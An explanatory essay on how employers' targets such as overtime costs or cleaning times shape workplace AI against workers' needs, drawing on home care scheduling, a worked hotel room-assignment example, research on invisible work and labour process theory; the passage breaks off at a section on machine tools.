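# When organisational targets override worker needs in the design of workplace AI

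## What does it mean for a target to override a worker's need?

Workplace AI is software that predicts, recommends or decides something in the course of a job, such as which aide to offer a shift, which report of child neglect to investigate or which exercise a pupil should do next. Managers usually choose it, and they do so with an organisational target in mind, a measurable goal such as cost per case, time per call or shifts filled per day. The people who work with it have their own needs, including safety, a bearable pace, discretion, fair pay, privacy and recognition of their skill. A tool can serve both, but sometimes the target overrides a need, meaning that a design choice serves the target by going against that need. Researchers who study social work, home care and school teaching in the United States count such overrides among several linked reasons why AI goes wrong in those jobs.

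Home care agencies send aides into the homes of elderly and disabled people to help with bathing, dressing, meals and cleaning. A coordinator at the agency decides which aide goes where, and starts phoning aides when a shift falls open. HHAeXchange, which sells software to these agencies, has built a program called CareMatch to take over the phoning. According to HHAeXchange's *Why We Built CareMatch*, the program scores each aide in the agency's pool on profile, availability and location, and contacts the best matches through an app. It then texts those who have not replied, and an automated voice and text agent follows up with any who still need prompting. The coordinator can step in at any point. HHAeXchange's *Meet CareMatch Your AI shift-booking agent* advertises these benefits to agencies: shifts filled ten times faster, 40% more coordinator capacity and 18% less overtime spending.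 The company's website also promotes ShiftMatch.AI, a matching program from CareConnect that agencies can use with HHAeXchange's software. According to HHAeXchange's *CareConnect*, ShiftMatch.AI reduces overtime by finding the "most compatible, lowest-cost caregivers" for each case.

An aide would draw up a different list. Solano-Kamaiko, Tan and Ming, with colleagues at Cornell, interviewed 22 home care workers, agency staff and worker advocates. The workers did not know that agencies were already using AI, mainly to match them to shifts. Participants feared for aides' autonomy and livelihoods, and expected that aides would have to prove the software wrong when it made a mistake. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the same interviews, reports that aides worried that matching algorithms ignore personality and compassion, and that automated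 scheduling would take away what little contact they have with the agency.

None of this is evidence about CareMatch in particular, but the complaint about contact is relevant to the sales figures because at least part of the extra capacity comes from removing coordinators' phone calls. Each call costs the agency money, but for an aide who works alone in other people's homes, it may be one of the few conversations with the employer all week.

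HHAeXchange also promises aides open shifts without a coordinator's favouritism, and clients whose language, location and care needs suit them. That could be a real gain, since a coordinator's favouritism hurts the other aides in the pool. But the National Council on Aging's *A New Era of Care* (2026), a review of AI across home care tasks, found very few rigorous, independent evaluations of such tools. HHAeXchange was quoting its figures while agencies were still joining a waiting list for the product.

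### Work that others undervalue

Home care is a devalued occupation, meaning that people poorly recognise its skill and that its pay and status are low for the education and experience it requires. It is also feminised labour, meaning work that people historically labelled women's work and that women still mostly do. According to figures collected by Kawakami and colleagues, women make up 85% of home care workers, 85% of social workers and 77% of primary and secondary teachers in the United States. In a short summary for a journal's blog, *AI Failure Loops in devalued work*, Kawakami (2026) calls feminised labour a particularly extreme example of devalued labour, so devalued labour can also include jobs that men do.

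Sociologists have several explanations for why care work pays badly even after allowing for education, and Kawakami and colleagues discuss two. On the "prisoners of love" account, employers justify low pay by treating care as an act of love that workers give out of goodwill. On the devaluation account, people undervalue work they associate with women because women have low standing in society. Both can be true at once, but greater public esteem for aides might change wages a good deal if low esteem is the cause, and only a little if the cause is workers' attachment to clients.

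Either account gives a reason to expect trouble with software. A worker who will not let a client down is likely to do the extra work that a clumsy tool creates, and the buyer never sees that work. A manager who thinks of an aide as a companion who tidies up will see little in the job that a program could get wrong.

### The AI failure loop

Kawakami and colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon University, built a theory on that second possibility. They first set it out in a one-page conference abstract, Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *AI Failure Loops in Feminized Labor*, and the full paper appeared in the journal *Big Data & Society* in 2026. An AI failure loop is a cycle in which disregard for workers' expertise produces poor AI tools, and those tools lower regard for the expertise further. It starts where too much confidence in AI meets too little confidence in workers. The paper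 names six ways in which this goes wrong:

- Expertise misunderstanding: developers and managers start from a mistaken idea of what the job takes.
- Managerial over worker needs: the tool serves the organisation's goals and targets at the workers' expense.
- Design exclusion: workers have no part in the design, or their views rank below those of other stakeholders.
- Inappropriate evaluation: the tests favour the AI and put the workers at a disadvantage.
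- Forced use: workers lack the power to refuse the tool.
- Unwarranted blame: workers take the blame for the tool's shortcomings and harms.

The paper's name for overrides, "Managerial over worker needs", is slightly misleading because the interests put first are not always those of managers. In home care, technology has mostly served doctors, nurses, patients and agencies. In schools, developers have aimed at students' learning, which is the purpose of schools. So the target behind an override may be entirely decent. In each case, someone other than the worker defined what the tool was for, and that definition left out the worker's side of the job.

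The paper presents the six modes as a web in which each makes the others more likely. When a target overrides a worker's need, for example, design exclusion becomes more likely. An agency that wants faster decisions has little reason to ask the people who make them what would help, and every reason to ask whoever is responsible for speed. In the child welfare case, design exclusion began with the brief, and the developers collected social workers' views only after they had built the model.

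Organisations also evaluate a tool against the target they bought it to meet. A district that buys tutoring software to raise achievement measures achievement, so its results leave out the hours teachers spend making the software fit their lessons. This unrecorded human work of making an AI system function in practice is called patchwork. Targets also lead to forced use because they depend on compliance. A risk score cannot speed anything up if staff ignore it, so the child welfare agency expected its staff not to disagree with the score "too often". When the promised gains do not arrive, the buyer tends to blame the workforce, which it already thinks little of, rather than the tool it chose.

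Software built around a target can cause managers to misunderstand workers' expertise, because it records only the work that bears on the target. Ming, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 13 aides employed by agencies in New York City about the parts of their work that others do not see, including the emotional side of care, and concluded that ill-suited tools reinforce this invisibility. A manager who finds no such work in the data may reasonably conclude that there is none, and will then commission the next tool on that assumption.

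The theory comes from a focused review of academic and grey literature (reports and other material outside the journals) on three occupations in the United States: social work, home health care and school teaching. The researchers chose these occupations because they had worked with people in each, over more than ten years in all, and they also drew on their own field notes and earlier papers. They noticed the common pattern while comparing the occupations, then searched further literature to develop it. They did not restrict the search to reports of trouble, but they chose settings they knew and read around a pattern they had already seen. This method gives a good account of how a mechanism works but a poor estimate of how often it operates. The paper describes tools in devalued occupations as "often" serving targets at workers' expense, but gives no count to support this. All three occupations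 are devalued, so the claim that devaluation is the cause rests on brief comparisons with doctors and judges, who can ignore a tool they dislike.

### Three conditions

The paper's one-line definition would cover many disappointments with software. A stricter use of "override" requires that workers had the need, that a design choice went against it, and that someone made that choice to meet a target.

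*Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling* asked nurses and nurse leaders what they wanted rather than presuming their needs. Leaders wanted AI scheduling mainly for efficiency and workload management, while nurses cared about recovery, life outside work and their individual circumstances. Both groups wanted fairness and a human planner with the final say. However, Kawakami and colleagues report that aides and teachers in design sessions often spoke up for clients or students and left out their own needs unless the designers prompted them. A worker's silence about a need is therefore weak evidence that the need is absent.

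Workers' needs also differ. In the home care example, CareMatch lowers overtime by giving priority to "underutilized caregivers". This hurts an aide who relies on overtime pay to cover the rent but helps one who cannot get enough hours, and an exhausted aide may be better off without the extra shift. Because the same rule overrides one worker's need and meets another's, anyone who claims that a target overrides a need has to say whose need it is.

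A harm results from a design choice only if a different design could have avoided it. Scheduling software can clearly be designed for different goals. In *A Participatory Artificial Intelligence Driven Shift‐Scheduling Application for Improving Sleep*, Kubo, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025) tested a program with 35 shift-working carers of elderly people. Over four months, each half of the group spent two months on the program's schedule and two on a handmade one. The program's goals came from counselling about fatigue: fewer shifts in a row, longer gaps between shifts, and no rotation in which each shift starts earlier than the last. Whether or not such a schedule improves sleep, the program shows that a scheduler can be designed around carers' rest, so a vendor that optimises for overtime spending has chosen that objective from several.

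Tenders, sales pages, default settings and the figures that managers review provide evidence of the target. CareMatch's target is easy to identify because the company advertises the overtime saving. A target can override a worker's need without anyone wishing the worker harm or breaking the law. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with European data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets, unfair schedules or excessive pressure.

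A purely technical failure does not meet this last condition. One App Store reviewer complains that HHAeXchange's mobile app is hard to navigate and frustrates both office staff and caregivers. If that is right, the app serves the agency no better than the aide, and the remedy is better engineering. Other cases are harder to classify, such as a matching program that takes no account of personality. If its developers could find no way to record personality, the program has a technical limit. If they could have asked aides about it but left the question out because it would slow down the filling of shifts, they overrode a need. The effect on the aide is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the program was designed.

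A trade-off that a worker has accepted is different from an override. CareMatch connects to a rewards scheme that agencies can use to reward aides for taking shifts that are hard to fill. An aide who takes an inconvenient Sunday shift for the reward has accepted a trade-off, provided the aide knows the terms and is free to refuse. The workers whom Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues interviewed did not know that an algorithm was matching them to shifts, so they could not have accepted its terms. Freedom to refuse is a matter of degree. HHAeXchange's app lets aides decline an open shift but informs the agency when they do, so how free they are depends on how the agency or the scoring uses that information.

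### How common is the software?

CareMatch is an example of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor, score or discipline workers. Some tools that can override a worker's need fall outside this category. A tutoring program in a classroom, for example, manages pupils more than it manages the teacher. But algorithmic management is the part that surveys have measured, and two recent surveys give very different totals.

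*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) analyses an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey asked about 15 uses of software to instruct workers (allocating schedules or assigning clients, for instance), monitor them (working time, speed, location, the tone of calls) or evaluate them (setting targets, rewarding, sanctioning, ranking). A firm counts as a user if it has any one of the 15. On that basis, the OECD brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* puts adoption at 90% in the United States, 79% on average in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

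These rates are high partly because the definition is broad, as the brief acknowledges. The software need not involve AI or even process the data it collects, so an electronic record of working hours can count. More than three-quarters of American managers said their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools. In the European countries, 69% of firms had software to instruct workers and 67% to monitor them, but only 35% had software to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 14% used such software to sanction poor performance.

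The other survey is a Flash Eurobarometer, a quick opinion poll for the European Commission, from October 2026. It covered small and medium-sized companies and mid-caps, the next size up. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that a further 21% planned to start. The 42% combines AI and algorithmic management, so a shop whose only such software is a customer chatbot may well be counted. The most common use was customer service, at 47%, followed by monitoring performance and productivity at 36%, and logistics, planning and staff scheduling at 30%.

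*EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) treats the 36% figure for software that monitors performance as a share of the companies that use AI tools, which would be about 15% of all the companies surveyed. EUbusiness presents it as a share of all the companies, but that cannot be right for the full set of figures, because 47% would then use a tool for customer service when only 42% use one at all. Most users called their use limited and experimental, and 49% of companies said they did not trust such systems for decisions about staff.

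The gap between 79% and 42% is therefore weak evidence of any change over time. The OECD counted firms that used software, however simple, for any of 15 managerial purposes. The Eurobarometer left out large employers and counted smaller companies that used AI or algorithmic management for any purpose. Neither survey is a good guide to the public agencies and school districts that employ many social workers and teachers.

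Both surveys collected answers from the employer's side, and neither included a question about whether a tool went against something workers needed. The closest evidence is from the OECD survey, in which 60% of managers whose firms use the software said it improved their own decisions, and 27% said it did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health.

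## How does an organisation's target get into a tool?

A target gets into a tool through a series of ordinary decisions. Someone pays for the tool and describes the problem it should solve. Developers choose what the model predicts or optimises, and what the screen shows. Managers then set the rules for using the tool and decide how to measure success. Different people usually make these decisions, often months apart.

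In a hypothetical hotel, for example, a supervisor divides the rooms among the attendants each morning and tries to give everyone a fair mix. Cleaning a room takes 28 minutes on average. The operations director wants to cut the average to 26 and buys a program to assign the rooms instead of the supervisor.

### The buyer and the brief

The director pays for the tool out of the labour budget, so the vendor's demonstration is about labour costs. Only the director is in the meeting, and the attendants have different complaints, about sore backs and trolleys that run out of linen. Rooms at this hotel may take too long to clean and attendants may also get hurt, but the two problems call for different programs.

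Software researchers noticed this split between buyer and user long before modern AI. In *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, Grudin (1988) asked why so much office software for groups (computer-supported cooperative work, or CSCW) had disappointed the companies that paid for it. One of his examples is a program that schedules meetings by finding a time when everyone's electronic calendar is free. The manager who calls the meeting benefits, but the program works only if the manager's subordinates keep electronic calendars. In the offices Grudin read about, people without a secretary rarely did. The program would find all their hours empty and book a meeting over their other commitments.

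Grudin thought the managers who approved such features were relying on intuition rather than being selfish. They could judge what people like themselves would find useful, but they judged poorly how much extra work a feature would create for others. His evidence comes from case studies of products, so it explains how the mistake happens but doesn't show how often.

His products also failed because subordinates could neglect them, which may not be true of today's tools. Grudin thought few companies would rewrite job descriptions for a calendar feature, though they would retrain, move or dismiss people to make a large computer system succeed. A hotel that runs all its housekeeping through one program has bought something closer to the large system. The split that made the meeting scheduler fail could therefore leave the room-assignment program in place for years, with the attendants doing the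 extra work. Grudin mentions a voice messaging system that failed until the telephone receptionists, who had been the alternative, were gone.

In *Managerial Visions*, Fox, Sobel and Rosner (2019) studied how managers in Seattle came to consider internet-connected dispensers and sensors for public restrooms. Over three years they visited 46 restrooms, interviewed 15 people in municipal maintenance and three representatives of a dispenser manufacturer, and talked informally with more than 50 others. Fox also worked for six months as a custodian and front-desk volunteer at two hygiene centres. Distributors pitched the devices to managers when supply contracts came up for bidding, and sometimes offered the machines free with a long contract. Managers came to describe the devices as upgrades that would save on maintenance. The manufacturer's head of sales looked forward to soap dispensers that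 would record each use alongside information about employees' restroom breaks, to check whether staff had washed their hands.

Kimberly-Clark, which makes paper towels and toilet paper, had developed a fuller system called Onvation with IBM. Its sensors report how much soap and paper is left and how many people have come through. At a trade show in 2017, the companies' representatives told managers that they had "no data", and that the system would put staff where and when they were needed. They added that a tablet with a dashboard made custodians feel "empowered".

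Fox, Sobel and Rosner expected that custodians would instead get short notice of their hours, see those hours change from week to week, and be sent home when the restrooms were quiet. They based this on the effects of similar scheduling in other service jobs, and did not watch Onvation schedule anyone. Their study is therefore strong evidence of what sellers promised and managers hoped for, but much weaker evidence of what happened to custodians. Custodians might well be glad of a light that saves them a trip to a full dispenser. The sales pitch has not changed much since. Sloan, a maker of restroom fixtures, says in *Commercial Restroom Reflections* (2025) that connected devices help facility managers do their own jobs more efficiently.

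### What counts as work

Once the director has described the problem, the vendor's developers have to decide what cleaning a room consists of. In the early 1990s, the ethnographer Diana Forsythe watched developers make this kind of decision when building expert systems, a common form of AI at the time that imitated a specialist's reasoning. As Kawakami and colleagues summarise her 1993 study, the developers did not count social activities and maintenance as "work", and they built systems that did not match what the experts did.

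AI researchers made the same omission when describing their own work, so it was not a slight aimed at other occupations. *A Web on the Wind* (Nardi, 1998), the introduction to a journal issue on invisible work, describes a later paper in which Forsythe found that these researchers described their jobs as programming and system design. They left out the meetings and conversations they needed to get any system built. People who overlook this much of their own work will probably also overlook much of a room attendant's.

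Suchman (1995), in *Making Work Visible*, made the related complaint that people too often assume how others perform a task instead of finding out. She also warned that a description of someone's work gives other people in the organisation some control over it. Star and Strauss (1999) took this further in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, arguing that no work is visible or invisible in itself, because people always see it through some indicator, such as straining muscles or a finished object. Nurses, for instance, do a lot of work that goes unnoticed. Recording it might win them credit, but it might also bring surveillance and leave less room for the discretion that good nursing depends on.

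In the hotel, the indicator is the time between two taps on a phone, one when the attendant enters a room and one when she leaves. That time is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what matters, here the effort of cleaning the room. It leaves out the time she spends walking to the linen store or talking to a guest who stops her in the corridor. Thirty minutes of stripping beds and scrubbing a bath also counts the same as 30 minutes of dusting.

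The developers now write down what the program should minimise. Let t(a, r) be the minutes that attendant a usually needs for room r, and let x(a, r) be 1 if the program gives her that room and 0 otherwise. The program picks the assignment with the smallest total of t(a, r) × x(a, r), provided that someone cleans every room and all attendants get the same number of rooms.

Suppose two attendants, Ana and Bea, have four rooms to clean. Two are checkouts, which need a full clean because the guests have left, and two are stayovers, where the guests are staying on. Ana needs 30 minutes for a checkout and 20 for a stayover, while Bea needs 40 and 22.

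| Assignment | Ana | Bea | Total | Minutes per room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checkout each | 50 | 62 | 112 | 28 |
| Ana cleans both checkouts | 60 | 44 | 104 | 26 |
| Bea cleans both checkouts | 40 | 80 | 120 | 30 |

The supervisor used to give them one checkout each. The program gives Ana both on every day like this one because she is good at them. The director gets his 26 minutes and Ana gets all the heavy rooms, which wear out her back, although nobody chose that result. The developers could have added a rule that no attendant may have two more checkouts than a colleague, but it would add eight minutes, or two minutes per room, and cancel the entire saving.

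A real hotel has easier ways to save time. A program that gives each attendant rooms along one corridor cuts walking time, which helps both the director and the attendants. So the objective "fewer minutes" does not by itself override anyone's need. But the program counts a minute saved by shortening Ana's walk the same as a minute saved by tiring her, unless somebody adds a rule that distinguishes them.

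Models that predict rather than optimise have a target built in the same way. Child welfare agencies wanted to know which children were in danger, and the developers of their risk scores had to choose a recorded event as a proxy for danger.

Nardi's introduction describes a case in which misunderstanding the work hurt the employer too. Michael Muller studied directory assistance operators at US West, an American telephone company. The company considered their work routine and designed a partly automated service around a standard call in which the customer knows what to ask for. Many customers did not know, and the operators helped them work it out. Muller and his colleagues redesigned the exchange between machine and operator to account for this. Customers and operators both preferred the new version to the first prototype, and it saved more of the operators' time per call.

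### The screen and the rules of use

Two programs with the same objective can feel very different to use. In the hotel, Ana used to get a list of her rooms for the day. She did the heaviest ones first and came back later to the guest who liked to sleep in. Now her phone shows one room at a time, with a countdown from 26 minutes, and the supervisor's screen ranks the attendants by their average. The program's calculation depends only on who cleans which room, so it would work just as well with a list and without the countdown or ranking. The vendor added those two features to keep everyone's attention on the 26 minutes. Showing one room at a time also stops attendants from choosing the order of their rooms, which no one had thought of as part of the job.

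Hotels already use software of this kind. In an interview study, unionised guest room attendants discussed a widely used algorithm for assigning rooms and how they would change it. Their ideas were about workload, transparency, and what the researchers call self-efficacy, roughly confidence in one's ability to do the job well. Only workload concerns the optimisation itself. An attendant could get a fair set of rooms and still not know why she got them or be unable to rearrange them.

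How much a bad screen matters depends on the rules for using it. If Ana may swap rooms with Bea, she can undo the program's assignment in a minute, but if every swap needs a supervisor's approval and a reason from a drop-down menu, she will mostly put up with it.

Rules can also make workers answer for decisions they have no power to make. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI systems. The doctors could weigh the software's suggestion and make the final decision. The bank staff worked with systems that approved or refused loans, and had to explain refusals to customers even though they had not made the decision. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common it is, but they do show that it occurs outside low-paid work. In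 the hotel, Bea will face it whenever a late guest delays her and she has to explain why she missed the countdown on a schedule she did not set.

### Measuring success

After three months the director compares the averages. Rooms used to take 28 minutes and now take 26, so he considers the program a success and renews the contract. He has no figures on sore backs. If two attendants have resigned, he attributes it to the usual turnover.

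Grudin explained why buyers rely on such simple comparisons. A developer can test a word processor by watching one person use it for an hour. Judging software that a whole group uses takes weeks of observation, with methods from anthropology and social psychology that cost more and give less precise answers. The director can already see the target on screen without any of this work.

The program may not account for all of the two-minute gain. Ana has learned to load her trolley before she taps in, because running out of linen halfway through a room ruins her average. She now does this before her shift starts, so the loading still takes time, but nobody records it or pays her for it.

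Her unpaid minutes are an example of patchwork. Fox, Shorey and colleagues (2023), in *Patchwork*, developed the idea from interviews and observation at two sites of waste work in the United States, where workers continually adjusted, unjammed and repaired the machines. Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025), an essay by one of the researchers, describes airport janitors who mop up the water that cleaning robots spill, so that passengers do not slip. It also describes sorters at recycling plants who take over by hand when a robotic arm jams and starts to miss objects. Workers also told Kang and Fox (2022), in *Stories from the Frontline*, that they worried about the safety of the devices in crowded areas.

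A dry airport floor looks like the robot's success even if a janitor dried it, so the better janitors are at making up for the robot's faults, the better its results look. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) highlights this aspect of the patchwork research, in which the work hides both the faults it makes up for and the people who do it.

### What 1,256 incidents can show

The studies so far are mostly close-up accounts of a few workplaces. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify the problem in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. They took all 1,256 incidents recorded up to November 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports. Using GPT-5, a language model, they identified 286 as having happened at work.

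They also surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about 171 work tasks, such as drafting a legal document. For each task they knew well, people rated what an AI system should be like on 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as whether it should be fast or explain itself, be imaginative or practical, and be basic or precise.

The researchers then used the language model to match the incidents to the tasks, and found at least one of the tasks in 214 incidents. For each match, they used the model to assess every pair of traits against the news reports. They counted a mismatch as a cause if the model's output indicated that the AI had shown the opposite of what the worker needed and that the incident would not have happened otherwise, and if the surveyed workers had preferred the trait the AI lacked. By this test, mismatches caused 83% of the incidents. The most common mismatch, found in 59% of the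 mismatched tasks, was a basic system where workers wanted a precise one.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues next asked who was responsible for the mismatches. They attributed a mismatch to developers if the surveyed developers had preferred the trait that workers did not want, which was the case for 74% of the mismatched tasks. The developers differed from workers most on speed and efficiency, leaning towards basic and fast systems while workers wanted precise and explainable ones.

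Several of the paper's figures do not agree with each other:

| What the paper reports | What its own counts give |
|---|---|
| 1,524 incident reports (abstract) | 1,256 incidents and 6,163 news reports (methods) |
| 66 workplace incidents dropped for lack of a matching task | 286 − 214 = 72 |
| 83% of workplace incidents caused by mismatch | 179 of the 214 with a matching task, or 63% of all 286 |
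| 35 incidents without a mismatch | 37 in another table, which would make it 177 of 214, still 83% |
| 74% of mismatched tasks attributed to developers | 293 of 378, or 78% |

Most of these slips are small. The mistake about the base of the 83% matters because the researchers did not test the other 72 workplace incidents for mismatches.

A bigger problem is that the test is easy to pass. One mismatch out of 12 pairs, on one task, is enough, and almost any mistake by an AI system can count as "basic" where the worker wanted "precise". A language model judges what would have happened otherwise, based on news reports. Two researchers checked its answers on 100 incidents and agreed with nearly all of them, but agreeing with answers they had been shown is easier than reaching the same answers independently.

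A mismatch can also occur without an override. In the legal sector, the typical incident involved a research tool that made up court cases. Lawyers did not want that, but it served no obvious target either. Much of the 83% is probably AI that worked badly for everyone.

The 74% figure is even weaker evidence. The developers surveyed had not built the tools in the incidents. They were American engineers, none of them in management, and they said what they would prefer for a given task. The paper describes the unwanted traits as ones that developers "deliberately designed", but the survey can only show that these engineers preferred traits similar to the faults in other people's products. The paper counts a gap of more than half a point on a five-point scale as a disagreement, so some of the differences may be slight. Nobody surveyed the managers who write the brief or the customers who pay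 for the tools. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that developers' choices reflect their organisations' priorities.

The survey also covered only tasks that people do at a computer, which leaves out most of what cleaners, home care aides and warehouse staff do all day. This limit affects how the study treats an incident at Amazon, which used software to manage the drivers in its Flex delivery programme and to decide whom to dismiss, mainly on punctuality. The software penalised drivers for traffic and difficult routes. The study analyses this as a human resources task, although it looks like a clear case of a target overriding a need. It therefore compares the software with the wishes of human resources staff, who wanted a system that explained itself, and leaves out the drivers who lost their jobs.

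### What workers want and what developers would build

The developers and workers in the incident study came from an earlier survey by Ranjit and colleagues (2026), *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, so the two studies are not independent. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues report that developers in that survey put more weight on AI being polite, strict and imaginative, while workers preferred it to be straightforward, tolerant and practical.

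Strictness might suit an employer who wants staff to follow procedure. Politeness and imagination serve no obvious cost or speed target, and look more like the tastes of people who build chatbots. So even where developers and workers clearly disagree, the employer's target can explain only part of the gap.

Other researchers have asked workers how much they want AI to do. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations, using a five-level scale from full automation to essential human control. Woodruff and colleagues held workshops with 54 knowledge workers from seven industries, who often expected generative AI to take over menial work under human review, and worried about losing skills and being treated as less than human. Lee and colleagues conclude from this research that workers have coherent preferences that vary with the task, but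 note that such studies mainly ask what workers want AI to do. An attendant might tell a survey that she would like software to plan her rooms, and object only when she sees which rooms she gets.

### Intention, ignorance or the purchase

An organisation's target can override a worker's need because someone chose that outcome, because nobody knew about the need, or because the person who knew was not the one paying for the tool. These causes call for different remedies, and what happens when the facts become known can often show which one applies.

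If ignorance is the cause, telling the people in charge should change the tool. US West's managers were enthusiastic about Muller's findings and acted on them, but his redesign also saved time, so they gave up nothing by adopting it. The hotel would be a harder test. Suppose Ana shows the director what the program does with the checkouts, and he learns that sharing them fairly would add two minutes per room. If he adds the rule, the cause was that he hadn't known, but if he keeps the program as it is, he has now chosen the target over protecting her back, whatever he intended when he bought it.

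Direct evidence of intention is rarer, since few people write their intentions down. In the Flex case, De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues quote an engineer who said that Amazon regarded the programme as a great success whose benefits outweighed the "collateral damage". This suggests people inside the company knew about the harm and accepted it, though it is one remark in a news story. Some employers may also want closer control over how people work. Labour process theory treats such control as a way to get profitable work out of the hours employers pay for. These employers might resist a change that loosened their control, even if it didn't make the work take longer.

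According to the purchasing explanation, a vendor may know about workers' sore backs and still not design for them because no customer has asked. Researchers could test this by comparing what one vendor supplies to different customers. If the vendor readily adds a limit on checkouts for a hotel whose union contract requires one, but ships the program without it everywhere else, neither ignorance nor ill will explains the difference. Tender documents and lists of optional features would show this better than interviews with developers. Participatory design, in which workers help to shape a tool, addresses ignorance directly but does much less about who pays for it.

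In practice the explanations overlap. A buyer who gains from not knowing has little reason to ask, and the failure to ask can be innocent, as in a Swedish home care case from Nardi's introduction. Managers there welcomed the computer system they were getting for forms and statistics. They solved many of their problems through an informal network of colleagues. A computer could also have supported that network, but nobody raised the possibility.

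Patchwork keeps managers unaware of a problem for longer, because they hear nothing about it as long as the workers cope. Complaint records are therefore unusually valuable evidence. Until the first complaint arrives, the director can honestly say that he did not know what his program was doing to Ana, but he can no longer say so if it is still giving her every checkout a year later.

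## What does labour process theory say about tools at work?

Labour process theory, which is Marxist in origin, is about how employers turn the working time they buy into actual work. A hotel that hires a room attendant for eight hours has bought what Marx called labour power, her capacity to work, which is distinct from the work she then does. Smith, in *Rediscovery of the Labour Process*, explains why this difference causes conflict. An employment contract usually fixes the wage in advance but leaves the work open, within common norms of fairness, and employers and workers never settle for long how much effort a day's pay should buy. The employer also depends on a person who may be tired or think the pace unreasonable. Management exists partly to close the gap between the capacity hired and the work done.

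Suppose the attendant earns $20 an hour. Cleaning a room costs the hotel $9.33 in wages if it takes her 28 minutes and $8.67 if it takes 26, under the same contract. If she saves the two minutes by working harder, her work has intensified, meaning that each hour requires more effort. The hotel's accounts would show the same saving if she had saved the time by walking less.

Marx divided the working day at the moment when a worker has produced enough value to cover her own wage. The employer keeps any value she produces after that, which Marx called surplus value. Qin and Cheon (2026) point out in *Labor, Capital, and Machine* that nobody can find that moment on a clock. The idea also depends on Marx's view that only human labour creates value, which most economists reject. Studies of workplaces can do without it, since the open contract is enough of a starting point for labour process theory.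 Thompson (2010) observes in *The Capitalist Labour Process* that critics who want more value theory have not connected it causally to what happens at work, and that prominent Marxists in the field leave it out of their own studies.

### Who does the planning

Harry Braverman revived Marx's analysis in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). In Qin and Cheon's summary, Braverman argued that managers break a complex job into narrow steps and keep the planning for themselves, leaving workers only to carry them out. Training gets shorter, labour gets cheaper, and workers find it harder to bargain because they are easy to replace. Braverman used the term deskilling for reorganising a job so that it needs less knowledge and judgement. He saw deskilling most clearly in the "scientific management" of Frederick Taylor, an engineer who timed workers' movements and prescribed how to make them.

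On this account, an AI tool gives employers a new way to take over planning that workers used to do. Developers train a model on records of what skilled people did, and the employer can then hire someone with less training to follow its output. Signs of this would be shorter training, lower pay grades and on-screen instructions given without reasons.

But the person who loses the planning is not always the lowest paid. In the hotel example, it was mainly the supervisor. In home care, matching software takes over the coordinator's judgement about which aide suits which client. Braverman's theory fits the coordinator's job better than the aide's, because the software does not change how the aide bathes and dresses a client.

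### Leeway, rules and games

Braverman's critics complained that the workers in his book hardly fought back. Over the next few years, Andrew Friedman, Richard Edwards and Michael Burawoy each developed an account that gave workers a larger role. Qin and Cheon describe all three.

Friedman (1977) argued that worker resistance pushes managers away from direct control, in which they supervise closely and treat workers "as though they were machines", and towards responsible autonomy, which gives workers some leeway and channels their initiative towards the firm's goals. An employer who followed this logic might present the same AI model's output as orders to workers who are easy to replace and as advice to workers whose goodwill matters. The contrast between the doctors and the bank staff whom Lee and colleagues interviewed fits this pattern. Smith adds that rigid control is expensive and can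 be counterproductive. An employer who underrates the skill in a job may therefore choose direct control where leeway would have worked better, and this is one way the AI failure loop could start.

In *Contested Terrain* (1979), Edwards divided control into direction, evaluation and discipline, and described three forms of control. Under simple control, a boss uses threats and favours in person. Under technical control, the machinery and the flow of work set the pace, as on an assembly line. Bureaucratic control works through written rules, job grades and career ladders. Edwards thought the form changed as firms grew, but Smith reports that later researchers see several forms coexisting.

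Algorithmic management can combine all three forms of control. A countdown on an attendant's phone is technical control, and a rule that three missed targets earn a warning is bureaucratic control. A supervisor who checks the ranking and then speaks to Bea privately is using simple control. Edwards's scheme also gives a reason to watch how a tool's use changes after it is bought. Software that assigns work also records who did it and how fast, and managers can later use those records to evaluate and discipline workers. Most firms in the OECD survey had not used such software for discipline.

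Burawoy went to work in a machine shop and asked why workers tried as hard as they did. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), he described a game they called "making out", in which they tried to beat the quota for a piece-rate job. Winning brought a bonus and some standing among workmates, and the game made the day more interesting while also getting the parts made. Burawoy concluded that workers consent to their own exploitation through such games, even when they think they are outwitting management.

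This implies that an AI tool's scores, badges and rankings can draw out effort that workers feel they chose to give, as researchers have since found in warehouse "work games". It is also another reason not to read silence as satisfaction. But Burawoy's theory makes it hard to tell when somebody simply likes a tool. A follower of Burawoy can call it consent to exploitation if Ana enjoys beating 26 minutes and resistance if she hates it. One practical check is whether managers tighten the target when workers beat it. If Ana's managers cut hers to 24 minutes, the game was a way of getting more work out of her.

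### The machinist and the tape

These accounts concern how employers use machines. Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, asked whether the same motives affect which machines get built. He studied machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal to shape. Machinists used to guide these tools with cranks and levers, and decided how fast to cut. This skill also let them hold back output, which they called pacing. They had many reasons for doing so, including the fear that managers would cut the rate for a job finished too quickly. The sociologist Donald Roy found that pacing was still common in the 1940s, in the shop that Burawoy studied thirty years later.

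After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to automate these machines.

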